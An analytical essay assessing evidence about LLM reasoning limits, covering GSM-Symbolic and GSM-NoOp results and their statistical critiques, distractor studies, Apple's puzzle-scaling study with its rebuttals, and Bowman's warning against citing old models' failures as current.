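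| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They write that performance drops for all the leading models when the names and numbers change, but their table shows small gains for Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini and almost no change for GPT-4o.

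Some of the published scores may be wrong. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned variant have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Several other pairs of related models match in the same way, which suggests copying errors.

Scores on questions with extra relevant clauses are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because those questions are harder for any solver. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of reasoning steps grew. But they acknowledge that an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so the comparison is imprecise.

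### Was the drop due to chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check the drop in scores when questions were given new names and numbers. This test treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Phi-3-mini's 50 scores on the new versions have a standard deviation of 2.94 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.94 / √50, or about 0.4. On that assumption, a drop of 4.3 points is about ten standard errors and looks far too large for chance.

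In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this test because the original questions are also a sample, and a small one. A score of 85% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's drop is only about 1.2 standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions.

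They argue that a student will solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether the student understands it, and that chance should play almost no part. On this view, a model's failure on a problem it has already solved, after only the names have changed, is already a sign of poor reasoning.

This reply supports the claim that models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they do worse on new versions on average. The amount of variation isn't surprising either. If Gemma2-9b had a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, compared with the actual 3.0. The difference of more than 12 points between its best and worst sets is about what one would expect from 50 scores with a standard deviation of 3.0.

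Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the original open models. They used a mixed model, which gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + effect of being a new version

Resampling the 100 templates 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty showed a significant change for only eight of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 20 models at the 5% level, so the effect is probably real for some of them. The other 12 could also have small losses that 100 templates are too few to reveal.

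### Did larger numbers make the problems harder?

Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger than those in the originals. A model might then lose points through mistakes in arithmetic, or because longer numbers are harder to keep track of. They measured the size of the numbers in each question as:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γ is a sum over all the whole numbers written as digits in the question. A question with the numbers 10 and 100 has a γ of 1 + 2 = 3, and multiplying either number by ten adds 1. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to their mixed model, the effect of being a new version was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

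Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers. They found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain a little over two of the 7.9 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost. But the check covers only whether the calculations were correct, and larger numbers might also lead a model to choose the wrong calculation.

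The wording of the prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight affected models with four other prompts, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer. For five of the models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. A drop that depends so much on the form of the solved examples is a poor measure of a general ability to reason.

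A minority of the open models, most of them small, still score lower on new versions of the questions. This loss may come partly from contamination, since models could have seen the original questions. GPT-4o showed no meaningful drop.

### One irrelevant clause

The losses on GSM-NoOp are much larger. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, o1-preview reduced the prices in a shop by 10% because they had been 10% lower the year before, although the question was about what the buyer should pay now.

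On GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to the questions, GPT-4o scored 31.8 points lower than on the questions that had only new names and numbers. Chance can't explain this drop, and larger numbers are an unlikely cause because both sets use the same templates. Phi-3-mini had the largest drop in the paper, "over 65%" from its score on the whole GSM8K test set. Its drop from the questions without the irrelevant clause was 62.7 points.

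Another objection is that some of the clauses might reasonably seem relevant. People usually mention small kiwis for a reason, so a reader may take the remark as an instruction to leave them out. One of the paper's examples asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but the question is confusingly worded. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores that would show how people read such questions.

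*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GSM-NoOp had not been released, so the post uses a substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of those clauses to be truly irrelevant.

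On the full set of 945 questions, the models' scores dropped about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 approved questions, the drops were between zero and two points, and none differed significantly from zero. Many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. One said that three of a player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could easily change the total.

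However, the filter may make the result look better than it is. A clause passes if a language model recognises it as irrelevant, so the filter probably favours clauses that other models will also ignore. This is adversarial selection in reverse, and it would make the drop smaller even if the rejected questions were sound. Claude Opus also judged the clauses, and the two models often disagreed, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. The drop was insignificant with either selection, but human judgments would be a better check.

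An experiment in the original paper also counts against ambiguity as a full explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight GSM-NoOp questions in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause. These examples should have shown the models how to read such clauses, but Llama3-8b did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models from 2024, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

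GSM-NoOp showed a real weakness in the models of 2024, at least the small ones, but we can't tell from its scores how much of the drop in accuracy came from ambiguous questions. Keeping the set private protects it from contamination but also prevents anyone else from checking the questions.

### Irrelevant information in newer tests

Formal problems avoid much of this ambiguity. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) builds maths problems from graphs that record which quantities depend on which others. A program can then add quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. Models made more errors as the number of distractors grew, roughly following a power law:

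error rate ≈ c × mᵏ

Here m is the number of distractors, c is a constant, and k is larger for problems with more reasoning steps. If k is 0.5, quadrupling the number of distractors doubles the error rate. The distractors led models to choose wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes.

*QMFOL* (2026) tests more recent models on logic problems with up to 20 distractors, using 576 problems at each level of distraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro made two errors without distractors (a score of 99.65%) and seven with 20 (98.78%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 81 errors (85.94%) to 135 (76.56%). Chance could explain Gemini's five extra errors, but not Claude's 54.

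Adding distractors also makes a problem longer, which could itself make it harder. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B, the model that distractors affected most, and found that the extra length accounted for little of its drop in performance. Irrelevant statements can therefore still mislead a model released in 2026, but the effect varies so much between models that one model's result can't be generalized to the others.

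### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row | (N + 1)² − 1 |
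| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river without leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to N |

Testing a model on larger puzzles is similar to using a challenge set, because the model should be able to solve them if it has learned a general method, but should fail if it has only learned familiar solutions. The larger puzzles aren't a challenge set in the strict sense, because no known shortcut gives the wrong answer on them.

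The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The reasoning models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, they did no better than ordinary versions of the same models, and sometimes worse. They did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more.

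Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities. As further evidence, they report that the models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included a method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker than it seems. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gives a procedure that leads directly to the solution, but the Checker Jumping prompt gives a search procedure that tries possible moves and goes back after a dead end. A model that followed it would still have to work through the search itself.

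### Impossible puzzles and long answers

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the study mistakes limits on what a model can write for an inability to reason. It also objects that the researchers did not check whether every puzzle had a solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The comment's human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

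The impossible puzzles were river crossings with at least six pairs, which need a boat for four people, but the study's boat held three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version of the paper. They point out that the models already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around the fourth.

The objection about length applies to the largest towers. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments). If one move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000. The prompt also asked for the full list of moves in both the working and the answer, so even 12 disks might not have fitted. The revised paper leaves out towers with more than 12 disks but keeps the 12-disk tower.

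Length limits can't explain why models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, which would take about 5,000 tokens even if the model wrote them twice. The first wrong move usually came after 40 or 50 moves, long before the models could have reached the limit.

A long solution also gives a model more chances to slip. If every move has the same probability p of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is p to the power of the number of moves:

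| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if p = 99% | Perfect solutions if p = 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 13% |

A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, but it doesn't completely fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which suggests that its chance of getting each move right, p, was about 99.8% or more. If p had stayed the same with eight disks, the model should have solved at least 60% of those puzzles, but its accuracy had collapsed. Its mistakes would also have been spread across the whole solution, whereas most came in the first fifth. The models seem to have made more errors per move in larger puzzles.

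Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models fail because they choose tokens partly at random. When they set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it chose partly at random. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token.

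The models' failure on short river crossings is the strongest evidence left, since neither length limits nor impossible puzzles can explain it, but it doesn't prove that the models can't reason in general. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. This would fit the idea that they depend on familiar solutions. But River Crossing may also be harder than Tower of Hanoi, despite its shorter solution. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for each move, while River Crossing requires the solver to check who is on each bank after every trip.

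Later reasoning models also lose accuracy on longer tasks, though more gradually. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell by about the same amount each time the number of required steps grew by a fixed factor. GPT-5 scored 27.8% on the hardest tasks. These tasks differ from the four puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would fail on those puzzles.

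### Old failures in descriptions of new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they described current ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's reading test with distracting sentences. Papers continued to cite it as evidence about current systems even after newer models had halved the error rate (scores are F1):

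| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Bowman also looked at ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained models. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. Such delays can be reasonable, because careful analysis takes time. But a reader who compares the latest successes with the latest published failures is often comparing different generations of models. Bowman thinks this damages researchers' credibility and leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

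The survey *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) draws conclusions about "LLMs" (large language models) largely from studies of BERT and similar models, including the 2019 HANS experiment. A reader in 2024 would probably have taken "LLMs" to mean systems like GPT-4, but none of those results are about such systems.

*GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking* now need the same caution, because they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o's score of 63.1% on GSM-NoOp is not evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, which lost at most two points on the filtered questions in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. The Opus 4.6 result doesn't apply to every current model either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost points on the logic problems in *QMFOL*.

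Testing newer models on the same sets would settle many of these questions, but contamination makes this harder as the sets get older. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic let researchers write new questions for each new model. This prevents a model from recalling answers, though it may still have learned the templates, as BERT did with HANS.
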